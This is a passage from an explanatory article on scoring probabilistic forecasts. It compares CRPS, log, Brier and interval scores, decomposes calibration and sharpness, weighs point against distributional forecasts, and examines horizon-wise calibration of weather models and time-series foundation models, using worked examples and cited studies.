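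Counting each member's distance to itself makes a small ensemble look narrower than the distribution it came from. If the three members are a sample from a wider forecast distribution, the average distance should cover only the six pairs of different members. This raises the average from 13.33 to 20 and gives an estimated CRPS of 1.67. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give a fast formula for this version of the estimate in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

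The CRPS also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 100%. It therefore averages stocking costs over every ratio of the cost of a missing unit to the cost of a surplus one, giving equal weight to the shop that should order the 80% quantile and the fishmonger who should order the 20% quantile. When the costs are known, the pinball loss at the matching quantile level evaluates the decision directly. The CRPS is more useful when the forecast has many users or when nobody knows their costs.

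The table applies all the scores to the one-month forecast, a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The weighted interval score uses the seven quantiles listed earlier for this forecast.

| Score | Unit | If demand is 100 | If demand is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "above 110" | none | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Log score | none | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Pinball loss, 80% quantile | product units | 1.7 | 9.3 |
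| Interval score, 90% interval | product units | 32.8 | 104.8 |
| Weighted interval score | product units | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| CRPS | product units | 2.3 | 14.5 |

The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS, but it is lower here because the seven quantile levels are unevenly spaced. With the Forecast Hub's 23 levels, the weighted interval score would be 12.8 for a demand of 120. Scores based on different sets of quantiles are therefore not comparable.

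### Calibration and sharpness in one number

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and sharp if its distributions are narrow. The average of a proper score reflects both, and it splits into three parts:

average score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance of high demand for each of 50 months and a 20% chance for each of another 50. Demand was high in 30 months of the first group (60%) and 10 of the second (20%), so it was high in 40% of all months. The average Brier score is 0.22.

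- Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The 80% forecasts were 20 points too high and the 20% forecasts were right, which gives ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.
- Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the overall frequency, and higher is better. The groups' frequencies, 60% and 20%, are each 20 points from 40%, which gives 0.2² = 0.04.
- Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall frequency of 40%. It is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and depends only on the outcomes.

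Always forecasting 40% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24, which is worse than the miscalibrated forecaster's score. That forecaster could improve their score to 0.20 by forecasting 60% instead of 80%.

The CRPS can be split the same way, which shows how a good forecast changes as the horizon grows. The table is for the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation. The forecaster knows the model, so the reliability term is zero.

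| Months ahead | Uncertainty | Resolution | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

By 16 months, a forecaster can no longer improve the score through resolution but can still worsen it through poor reliability. Keeping the one-month spread of 10 units would add about 0.5 to the score, making it worse than the historical distribution's.

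A proper score combines calibration and informativeness, so a forecaster can trade one for the other. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, warn that fitting a model to a proper score doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. When the model can't represent the true distribution, the version with the best score may be miscalibrated but more informative than a calibrated one.

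### Forecasts that are too narrow at long horizons

For the random walk, keeping the one-month spread at every horizon is a much bigger mistake, because the true spread never stops growing. Let *s* be the true standard deviation and σ the forecast one, with the forecast centred correctly. Then:

expected CRPS = (√(2(σ² + *s*²)) − σ) ÷ √π

expected extra log score = *s*²/(2σ²) − ½ − ln(*s*/σ)

When σ = *s*, the first formula gives the ideal CRPS, *s*/√π, and the second gives zero. The table shows how much keeping σ at 10 worsens the scores.

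| Months ahead | Ideal CRPS | CRPS with one-month spread | Increase in CRPS | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 12.2 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 16 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 21% | 6.1 |
| 60 | 43.7 | 56.7 | 30% | 27.5 |

At 16 months, intervals that should contain 90% of outcomes contain 32%, yet the CRPS is only a fifth worse than ideal. It can never be more than 41% worse than ideal, because as the errors grow, the narrow forecast becomes more like a single number. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, which here averages √2 times the ideal CRPS. The log score has no such limit, because its penalty grows with the square of the error.

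If demand after 16 months is 180 units, two true standard deviations above the centre, the CRPS is 74 for the narrow forecast and 58 for the right one, and the log scores are 35.2 and 6.6.

The CRPS and the log score also penalize errors in spread differently. If the forecast standard deviation is half the true one, the expected CRPS is 8% above the ideal, and if it is double, 16% above. The log score penalizes the narrow forecast more, by 0.8 compared with 0.3 for the wide one. A forecaster who is unsure of the spread therefore has a reason to err on the narrow side under the CRPS and on the wide side under the log score.

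The air-pressure forecasts fit this pattern. Optimizing the CRPS gave the smallest of the four factors, 1.62, and optimizing the log score gave the largest, 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the large factor to days when the five ensemble members almost agreed, so the forecast was nearly certain and the log score penalized some misses extremely heavily. But the 90% intervals reached their stated coverage only at a factor of 2.11, so the CRPS factor made them too narrow. Wessel and colleagues also call it well known that fitting a model with the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than fitting it with the log score.

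The log score's severity can also be a drawback. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many beds a hospital will need. Forecast *F* has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and *G* has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The hospital then needs 190 beds. The log score is slightly better for *F* (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider distribution put slightly more probability on 190. The weighted interval score is clearly better for *G* (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. Preparing for the 95% quantile would have given the hospital 118 beds under *F* and 128 under *G*, so *G* was more useful, although both were far too low. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit cases where a single badly wrong forecast is very harmful.

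Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

### Errors in the tails

Scoring a forecast on a single yes-or-no question can fail to reveal a bad distribution. At 16 months, the narrow and ideal forecasts both give a 50% chance that demand will exceed 100, so they get the same Brier score on that question. At a threshold of 125, the narrow forecast gives 0.6% and the ideal one 26.6%, and their expected Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.20.

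*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a similar problem in language models' forecasts about simulated worlds. On yes-or-no questions, capability had a correlation of 0.45 with performance across 27 models. On matched questions about quantities, scored with the CRPS, the correlation at a long horizon was −0.42. The form of the question doesn't explain the reversal, because the correlation was positive again, at 0.50, when the models' quantile forecasts were converted to single-threshold probabilities and scored with the Brier score. The paper attributes the difference to the upper tail, which the CRPS includes and a single threshold leaves out. A benchmark made up only of yes-or-no questions could therefore rank forecasters in the wrong order for anyone who cares about extreme outcomes.

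The CRPS can also miss errors in the tails if the extreme outcome is rare enough. Suppose the one-month forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and it is right except for a 2% chance that a rival's factory closes. Demand would then jump to around 200 units, with the same standard deviation. A forecaster who ignores the possible closure keeps the one-month forecast unchanged.

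| Score | Cost of ignoring the 2% risk |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.5% worse than ideal |
| CRPS counting only thresholds above 150 | 2% worse |
| Pinball loss, 99% quantile | 68% worse |
| Log score | 0.9 higher |

The second row is a threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight. With weights of 1 above 150 and 0 below, it equals the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing every value below 150 with 150. It remains proper because the weights depend on the threshold, not the outcome. Scoring forecasts only in months when demand exceeded 150 would be improper because it would reward a forecaster for always predicting a jump.

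But the weighting helps very little here, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0% from one of 2%, and ignoring the risk barely worsens the score at any threshold. The error matters to a user whose cost ratio makes a 2% risk worth acting on, which is why the 99% pinball loss shows it so clearly. The true 99% quantile is 200 units, while the forecaster's is 123. A company that would lose 99 times as much from a shortage as from a surplus should choose a score that reflects that ratio, such as the 99% pinball loss.

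Some recent methods check the tails separately. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) describes checks of tail calibration, which test whether extreme events are as frequent and as severe as forecast. Its method looks for errors in each specific forecasting situation and then corrects the distribution. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, object to single-number scores in general, because a CRPS doesn't show whether a forecast fails in the tails or near the centre. They plot the average width of a forecaster's intervals against the average distance by which outcomes miss them, for intervals of every width.

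Wessel and colleagues tried to train forecasting models to be calibrated in the tails. They fitted three types of model to UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible generative models, and none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Adding either a threshold-weighted score or a direct penalty for miscalibrated tails to the fitting improved forecasts of extreme winds but made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated.

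## Scoring a probabilistic forecast against a point forecast

Many forecasters still publish a single number, so evaluators may have to compare one forecaster's distribution with another's point forecast. The CRPS allows this because a point forecast is a distribution with no spread. But a point forecast is also a summary of its author's beliefs, and the best summary depends on the error measure.

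### The mean, the median or something else

Suppose five values of next month's demand are equally likely: 70, 90, 100, 110 and 230 units. The 230 is possible because a wholesaler may place a large order. The median is 100 and the mean is 120. Three forecasters know this distribution exactly but report different numbers.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute percentage error |
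|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4,100 | 38 | 23.5% |
| 100 (median) | 3,600 | 36 | 23.9% |
| 120 (mean) | 3,200 | 44 | 36.3% |

All three forecasters have the same information, but each forecast is best on a different measure. As in the stocking examples, the mean minimizes the squared error, and the median minimizes the absolute error, which counts a unit too many the same as a unit too few. The percentage error divides each miss by the outcome, so a miss of a given size counts more when demand is low. The best forecast on that measure is therefore below the median.

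Using the wrong measure can rank forecasters in the wrong order. If a contest asks for the median but uses squared error, a forecaster who wrongly reports 110 gets a score of 3,300 and beats the one who correctly reports 100.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knows each day's volatility and reports the true mean, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who ignores the data, has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. This is because the values are skewed, with a median only 0.455 times the mean. Reporting the median instead lowers the statistician's absolute error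 to 0.86.

Gneiting recommends that anyone who requests a point forecast either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean, and choose a measure that suits that summary. Few organisers did either at the time. Weather researchers mostly used squared error, while percentage error was the most common measure in three of the four business surveys he cites.

For the random-walk product, the mean and median are both 100, so the choice between them doesn't matter. When shocks are proportional to the level of demand, the choice matters more at longer horizons. Suppose each month's shock multiplies demand by a random factor whose logarithm has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The median stays at 100 at every horizon, but the mean is 100.5 after one month, 108 after 16 and 135 after 60.

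### The gain from stating a distribution

The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, because the term that rewards spread is zero. An average CRPS of 6 units can therefore be compared directly with an average absolute error of 8 units. The log score doesn't allow this comparison for a continuous quantity, because it gives a point forecast an infinite penalty for any miss.

If the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ, the best possible scores are:

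- ideal distribution: σ/√π = 0.564σ
- ideal point forecast: σ√(2/π) = 0.798σ

The distribution scores 29% lower than the point forecast for any σ, so the relative gain is the same at every horizon. The absolute gain grows with σ, as it does here for the random walk.

| Months ahead | Ideal point forecast | Ideal distribution | Gain (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
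| 16 | 31.9 | 22.6 | 9.3 |

For the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation, the gain levels off at 3.9 units.

The 29% is an average over users with different costs. A shop that loses as much on a missing unit as on a surplus one saves nothing by using the distribution. The earlier shop, which loses four times as much on a missing unit, saves 30%, and one that loses 19 times as much saves 74%.

The gain is similar for other common shapes: 25% for a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal), 28% for an exponential and 33% for a uniform. It cannot exceed 50%. The gain reaches that limit when the outcome is equally likely to be zero or one, where the distribution has a CRPS of 0.25 and the point forecast has a CRPS of 0.5.

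A point forecast can still score better in a particular month. A forecast of 100 units beats the ideal one-month distribution whenever demand is within 2.6 units of 100, which happens about 21% of the time.

The comparison also depends on how accurate each forecast's centre is. An ideal normal distribution has an average CRPS 0.71 times the average absolute error of its own median, so another forecaster's point forecast scores better only if its average absolute error is less than 71% of that median's.

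### When the distribution loses

Stating a distribution can be worse than stating only its centre. Suppose that a normal forecast has the right centre and a standard deviation of σ, while the true standard deviation is *s*. The distribution and the point forecast have the same expected score when:

(√(2(σ² + *s*²)) − σ) ÷ √π = *s*√2 ÷ √π

Multiplying by √π, moving σ to the right and squaring both sides gives:

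2σ² + 2*s*² = σ² + 2√2σ*s* + 2*s*²

This simplifies to σ = 2√2*s*, or about 2.8 times the true standard deviation. Any narrower distribution scores better than the point forecast, even one that is far too narrow. At one month, when the true standard deviation is 10 units, the forecaster could state any standard deviation up to 28 units and still score better than the point forecast.

Such extreme overstatement is most likely at long horizons. A forecaster who applies the square-root rule to the 0.8 series states a standard deviation of 40 units at 16 months, when the true value is 16.7, but the distribution still scores better than the point forecast. From month 23 onwards, it scores worse. Lunsford and West's random-walk model probably also scored worse than a point forecast, since its ten-year intervals for series that return to an average were more than four times as wide as those of the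 mean-reverting model.

A biased centre harms both kinds of forecast, but it harms the point forecast more. The table gives the expected scores of a point forecast and a distribution with the same wrong centre, one month ahead, when the true standard deviation is 10 units.

| Centre is off by | Point forecast | Distribution with a standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation above which the distribution loses |
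|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 15.4 | 75 |

A forecaster with a biased centre therefore has more reason to state a distribution, and more room to make it too wide.

But if the rival's point forecast has the right centre, it scores 8.0 and beats the distribution whose centre is off by 10 units. In general, a distribution with the right spread loses to an unbiased point forecast if its centre is off by more than 0.93 standard deviations. That is 9 units at one month and 37 at 16 months, so a bias of constant size matters less as the horizon grows, while a bias in the trend matters more. When a forecaster estimates the drift from 61 months of data, a typical error is 1.3 units a month. By month 52, this error puts the centre off by more than 0.93 standard deviations, so the distribution loses to a point forecast that uses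 the true drift.

### Building a distribution from a point forecast

One objection is that the comparison is unfair to point forecasters. Someone who forecasts 100 units doesn't mean that 99 and 101 are impossible. They may know a lot about the uncertainty but have had nowhere to state it.

A forecaster can turn a point forecast into a probabilistic one by adding each of their past errors at the same horizon to it. Suppose the last five errors were −25, −8, 3, 12 and 28 units. A demand forecast of 100 units then becomes an ensemble of 75, 92, 103, 112 and 128. If demand turns out to be 115, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, is 15 for the point forecast and 8.1 for the ensemble. If demand is 100, the point forecast scores 0 and the ensemble 5.1.

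If errors at each horizon always follow the same distribution, a reader can recover it from a long enough record of past errors, and the 29% gap disappears. The remaining advantage of a stated distribution is that the forecaster can show when the outcome is less certain than usual, which is why intervals that followed the volatility scored best in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation.

At long horizons, it is hard to find enough past forecast errors. Krüger and Plett (2024) faced this problem in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* with forecasts of a calendar year's GDP growth, which institutions update as the year approaches. Their 1,307 forecasts for Germany from 1991 to 2022 covered 525 different horizons, measured to the day, so they had only about 2.5 errors per horizon. They therefore combined errors from neighbouring horizons, assuming that uncertainty never shrinks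 as the horizon grows.

For a forecast made in mid-September, the resulting 80% interval extends 0.34 percentage points on either side for the current year and 2.01 points for the next. Krüger and Plett argue that a statement such as "2.1% this year and 1.7% next year" is misleading because it presents the two numbers as equally reliable.

They also compared intervals built from past errors with the probabilities that US professional forecasters had stated. For each year, they averaged the intervals from three methods.

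| 80% intervals, US, 1981–2022 | Coverage | Average width (points) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, from past errors | 77% | 2.26 | 4.07 |
| GDP growth, stated by forecasters | 86% | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| Inflation, from past errors | 78% | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Inflation, stated by forecasters | 86% | 2.25 | 3.35 |

The forecasters' own intervals were too wide, especially at short horizons, and differences at the longest horizons weren't statistically significant. Krüger and Plett also fitted the past-error method to all the other years, including later ones, which gave it information no forecaster had at the time. Still, the result shows that a point forecast with a good record of errors can be more useful than a distribution based on judgement.

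A more flexible method also corrects the centre of the distribution. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) uses past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to find the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, on the condition that a higher point forecast can't lower any quantile. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) applies this separately at each location and lead time, so the spread can grow with the horizon.

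Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) use the method in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* to compare point forecasts that may be different summaries of a distribution. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a skewed distribution and reported its mean, median and 90% quantile each time.

| Reported summary | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | CRPS after conversion |
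|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

All three summaries contain the same information, and the conversion gives them the same score. That score is 30% below the median's absolute error, which is close to the reduction for a normal distribution.

This measures how good a forecast could be after correction. A temperature model that is always three degrees too warm scores the same as it would without the bias. The conversion also uses the outcomes it is scored on, whereas a forecaster at the origin has only earlier errors, so the score is slightly optimistic. It is better for comparing models than for judging what each forecaster published.

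### One- and two-week forecasts of COVID-19

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, scored probabilistic and point forecasts together. Thirteen teams forecast weekly cases and deaths between October and December 2020. Most gave 23 quantiles, but the organisers also accepted point forecasts. They fixed the evaluation rules before the study began and used the weighted interval score, which equals the absolute error for a point forecast.

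A trend model from the Swiss Data Science Center gave only one-week-ahead point forecasts. The table compares it with the study's main combined forecast, the median of the teams' values at each quantile.

| One week ahead | Trend model, absolute error | Combined median, absolute error | Combined distribution, weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 10,963 | 11,534 | 8,094 |
| German deaths | 357 | 200 | 135 |
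| Polish cases | 7,633 | 14,196 | 8,862 |
| Polish deaths | 154 | 215 | 148 |

For German cases, the trend model's central forecast was more accurate, but the combined distribution had the better score. For Polish cases, the trend model's error was 54% of the combined median's, and the trend model had the better score even though its forecast was treated as certain. For Polish deaths, the ratio was 72% and the scores were almost equal. That ratio is close to the 71% threshold for an ideal normal distribution, although the combined forecasts were far from ideal.

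For forecasts two weeks ahead, a University of Southern California team's model, which gave point forecasts in nearly every week, had an average error of 30,891 for German cases and 24,138 for Polish cases. The combined distribution scored 25,017 and 24,620, respectively. The evaluation covered only ten weeks in two countries, so a few unusual weeks could have changed the ranking. One such week came in November, when Poland added 22,000 earlier cases to its records.

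### Time-series models at longer horizons

Around 2023, machine-learning researchers working on time series were split between those who built point forecasting models for long horizons and those who built distributional models and tested them mostly at short horizons. In *ProbTS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of model on the same data, using the CRPS and the absolute error, each divided by the average size of the series.

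At short horizons, the distributional model's advantage came from its distribution. For electricity use over the next 24 hours, the point model PatchTST and the distributional model CSDI, which generates sample paths, had similar errors (0.067 and 0.065), but CSDI's CRPS was 0.050, a quarter lower than PatchTST's.

The table shows scores for longer forecasts of electricity transformer temperature, which was recorded every 15 minutes. Each score is an average over all steps up to the stated length.

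| Length of forecast | PatchTST, absolute error and CRPS | CSDI, absolute error | CSDI, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps (1 day) | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| 192 steps (2 days) | 0.295 | 0.377 | 0.291 |
| 336 steps (3.5 days) | 0.323 | 0.419 | 0.322 |
| 720 steps (7.5 days) | 0.353 | 0.578 | 0.448 |

CSDI scored clearly better than PatchTST over one day but clearly worse over 7.5 days. Its CRPS was about 23% below the absolute error of its central forecast at every horizon, so the benefit of having a distribution hardly changed. The central forecast got worse relative to PatchTST's, with an absolute error 13% larger over one day and 64% larger over 7.5 days.

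Zhang and colleagues describe long-horizon distributional forecasting as a significant challenge. One reason is that models such as TimeGrad forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast into the next step, so errors accumulate, especially when the data have a strong trend. But distributional models did best at every forecast length on road traffic, where daily patterns are strong, and CSDI also did best at every length on weather data. When Zhang, Wen and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, they added that better rescaling of the data could greatly improve step-by-step models at long horizons, so part of the weakness came from how researchers had prepared the data.

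The benchmark scores point forecasts as if they were certain, which understates how well the point models could do if a user built distributions from their errors. If PatchTST's errors were normal and the distribution fitted them well, its one-day CRPS would be about 0.19, better than CSDI's 0.236. More recent general-purpose models often produce distributions directly, so their calibration at each horizon matters more than this scoring problem.

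### Why weather maps blur

When a model learns by minimizing an error measure, the choice of measure also affects its forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. The table gives the average scores over the two towns. The ensemble's squared error is that of its average forecast.

| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
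|---|---|---|
| Storm at A, calm at B | 450 | 15 |
| 15 metres per second at both | 225 | 15 |
| Ensemble of two futures, a storm at A or at B | 225 | 7.5 |

When a storm will hit either town A or town B, squared error favours forecasting winds of 15 metres per second at both, which can't happen. If a sharp forecast puts the storm at A and it goes to B, squared error penalises the forecast twice, once for the storm that didn't arrive at A and again for the one it missed at B. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. A day ahead, the position of a storm is usually clear enough for the mean to look like real weather. As the horizon grows, the mean covers more possible positions, and a model trained on squared error produces smoother and smoother maps.

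Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that blurring a forecast can improve its root mean squared error while making it useless in practice. This makes it difficult to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones, because many AI models are trained to minimize squared error, whereas physics-based models follow equations and don't minimize any score.

Gneiting and colleagues addressed this by converting both kinds of forecast into distributions. Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast still beat the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so its lead wasn't only due to squared error. The physics-based model's converted score was very close to the CRPS of the centre's real ensemble, which suggests the conversion is a reasonable stand-in for a full probabilistic forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based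 Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the method to extreme weather by weighting the CRPS.

Another solution is to train an ensemble on the CRPS, which gives a better score to two sharp futures than to one blurred one. FourCastNet 3 does this with 16 members in training. Over 2020, its 50-member ensembles scored better than the European centre's physics-based ensemble and almost as well as GenCast, a leading AI ensemble. Individual members kept a realistic amount of fine detail for 30 days or more, so each one is a plausible map, though not necessarily accurate for a particular day that far ahead.

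The CRPS alone doesn't guarantee plausible maps, because forecasters usually calculate it at each place separately. In the storm example, shuffling the ensemble's values gives one future with storms at both towns and one with no storm at all, but the CRPS is still 7.5. Bonev and colleagues report that NeuralGCM, also trained on the CRPS, still blurs fine detail, and that other AI ensembles add small-scale noise. They trained FourCastNet 3 on an additional score that compares patterns across the globe at every scale, from continents down to small weather systems.

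The European centre has run its own CRPS-trained AI ensemble operationally since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared its wind forecasts with those of the physics-based ensemble at 9,246 weather stations over five months. They scored the medians by absolute error and the distributions by CRPS. Before correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at all horizons from one to 15 days. The AI ensemble's coarser grid, about 30 kilometres instead of 9, may explain part of the gap at individual stations. Correcting both ensembles with their past errors removed most of the gap. The remaining differences were mostly significant only at short horizons, where the physics-based forecasts were still better.

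## Calibration and coverage at each horizon

A proper score ranks forecasts but doesn't show why one scored badly. An ensemble with a poor CRPS at ten days may be too narrow, too wide or off-centre, and each fault needs a different correction. Forecasters therefore also check calibration directly, most often with interval coverage, a histogram or a comparison of spread and error, although a bad forecast can pass any of these checks.

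### Coverage, histograms and spread

Checking coverage reliably takes many forecasts. Over 100 independent forecasts, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals contain 90 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of three. There are rarely that many forecasts at long horizons. Ten years of monthly sales contain only seven separate 16-month periods. With seven forecasts, a forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated has a 15% chance of covering five or fewer outcomes, and one whose true coverage is 70% has an 8% chance of covering all seven.

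Coverage also doesn't show which side the misses fall on. Suppose the forecast for month four of the random walk has the right standard deviation, 20 units, but is centred on 110 instead of 100. Its 90% interval covers 86% of outcomes, which looks nearly right, but demand falls below the interval 13% of the time and above it less than 2%.

A histogram of probability integral transform values shows such a bias. Each value is the probability a forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the one-month forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, demand of 110 gives a value of 0.84 and demand of 95 gives 0.31. When forecasts are calibrated, the histogram is flat, with a fifth of the values between 0 and 0.2, a fifth between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. The table shows the expected shares for month four, when the true standard deviation is 20 units.

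| Forecast for month four | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 10) | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% |
| Too wide (standard deviation 40) | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% |
| Centred 10 units too high | 37% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 9% |

Narrow forecasts give a U shape, wide ones a hump, and biased ones a slope.

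Weather forecasters more often compare an ensemble's spread with its error. For a reliable ensemble, the two match on average, so the ratio of spread to error is 1. For the random walk, a forecaster who kept the one-month spread would have a ratio of 0.5 at four months and 0.25 at 16. Bias also lowers the ratio, because it raises the error. The forecast centred 10 units too high has the right spread but a ratio of 0.89, the same as an unbiased ensemble that is slightly too narrow. An ensemble that is too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones can have a ratio of exactly 1.

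### Calibrated and useless

The historical distribution passes all three calibration checks. For the series that keeps 0.8 of each deviation from one month to the next, its 90% interval runs from 73 to 127 units. Over many months, that interval contains 90% of outcomes, the histogram is flat, and the spread matches the error. At one month it is still a poor forecast because it ignores current demand. Its expected CRPS is 9.4, compared with 5.6 for a forecast that uses current demand.

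The interval's coverage depends on current demand. When demand is 100 this month, next month's demand falls between 73 and 127 about 99% of the time. When it is 130, the correct forecast is centred on 124, and next month's demand falls within the same interval only 63% of the time. A shop that relied on the interval would find it unreliable in months when demand was unusually high, which may be when it most needs a forecast.

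### Why the horizons need separate checks

The same cancellation happens across horizons. If 90% intervals cover 99% of outcomes in the first half of the forecast and 81% in the second half, their pooled coverage is 90%. The pooled figure looks correct, but 19% of outcomes in the second half fall outside the intervals instead of 10%.

Suppose a forecaster gives the random-walk product the same interval, 58 to 142 units, for each of the next 12 months. The interval covers 90% of outcomes pooled over the year, but its coverage falls from nearly 100% in month one, when it is about 2.6 times as wide as it should be, to 96% in month four and 77% in month 12. A forecaster who tuned the width until pooled coverage reached 90% would arrive at this interval and might see no need to adjust it further.

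### Fourteen time-series foundation models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) measures how much pooling hides in current AI forecasting models. A time-series foundation model learns from a large, varied collection of series and can then forecast a new series without further training. The study tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations covering energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing. Some models give their forecasts as a formula or a list of quantiles, while others generate sample paths, so the researchers compared them using the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

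Suppose a forecaster uses a standard deviation of 15 units for a random walk at both one month and four months, when the true values are 10 and 20. Then 97.3% of outcomes fall below the stated 90% quantile at one month, and 83.2% do at four months.

- The pooled error first averages the two shares, which gives 90.2%, and then compares the result with 90%. It is 0.2 percentage points.
- The horizon-wise error compares each share with 90% first, which gives 7.3 and 6.8 points, and then averages. It is about 7 points.

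The pooled error is never the larger of the two, because positive and negative errors cancel only when they are averaged first. The study's figures average these errors over all nine quantiles.

Horizon-wise error was larger than pooled error in 98% of the model–dataset pairs, and 40% larger on average. The table gives both errors and the error at the worst horizon, in percentage points, for six of the models.

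| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Worst horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The researchers estimated them from 100 sample paths per forecast. Small samples can distort quantiles, but the errors hardly changed with 500 paths, so the intervals really were too narrow.

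Even a perfect model would show some gap between pooled and horizon-wise error, because measured coverage at each horizon fluctuates by chance. The researchers therefore simulated the gap that would arise if true coverage were the same at every horizon. Among the pairs with at least 50 forecast windows, 86% had a larger gap than chance would explain.

For 21 of the configurations, the study also tested longer forecasts. All errors grew, and the gap between pooled and horizon-wise error nearly tripled.

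| Average length of forecast | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Worst horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 steps | 5.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 1.7 |
| 491 steps | 8.5 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| 737 steps | 9.7 | 14.4 | 29.7 | 4.7 |

A large gap between pooled and horizon-wise error can arise even when a model doesn't get worse with distance. When Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle for the next 48 hours, its pooled coverage error was only 0.8 points, but its horizon-wise error was 9.8 points. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points in opposite directions largely canceled out when pooled. Someone who needed the forecast for a particular hour would still face that hour's full error.

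The study also grouped forecasts at the same horizon by the value they predicted. When Moirai-Small predicted high pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme, as pollution was often lower and traffic often faster than predicted. These errors did not show up in the horizon-wise error because they were largely cancelled by errors in forecasts of low pollution and fast traffic.

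### One correction for every horizon

A forecaster can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. If 90% of past outcomes fell below the model's 96% quantile, the forecaster publishes that quantile as the 90% quantile. Doing the same at every level produces a map from the model's probabilities to corrected ones. The study tested several standard ways to fit this map, and they gave similar results.

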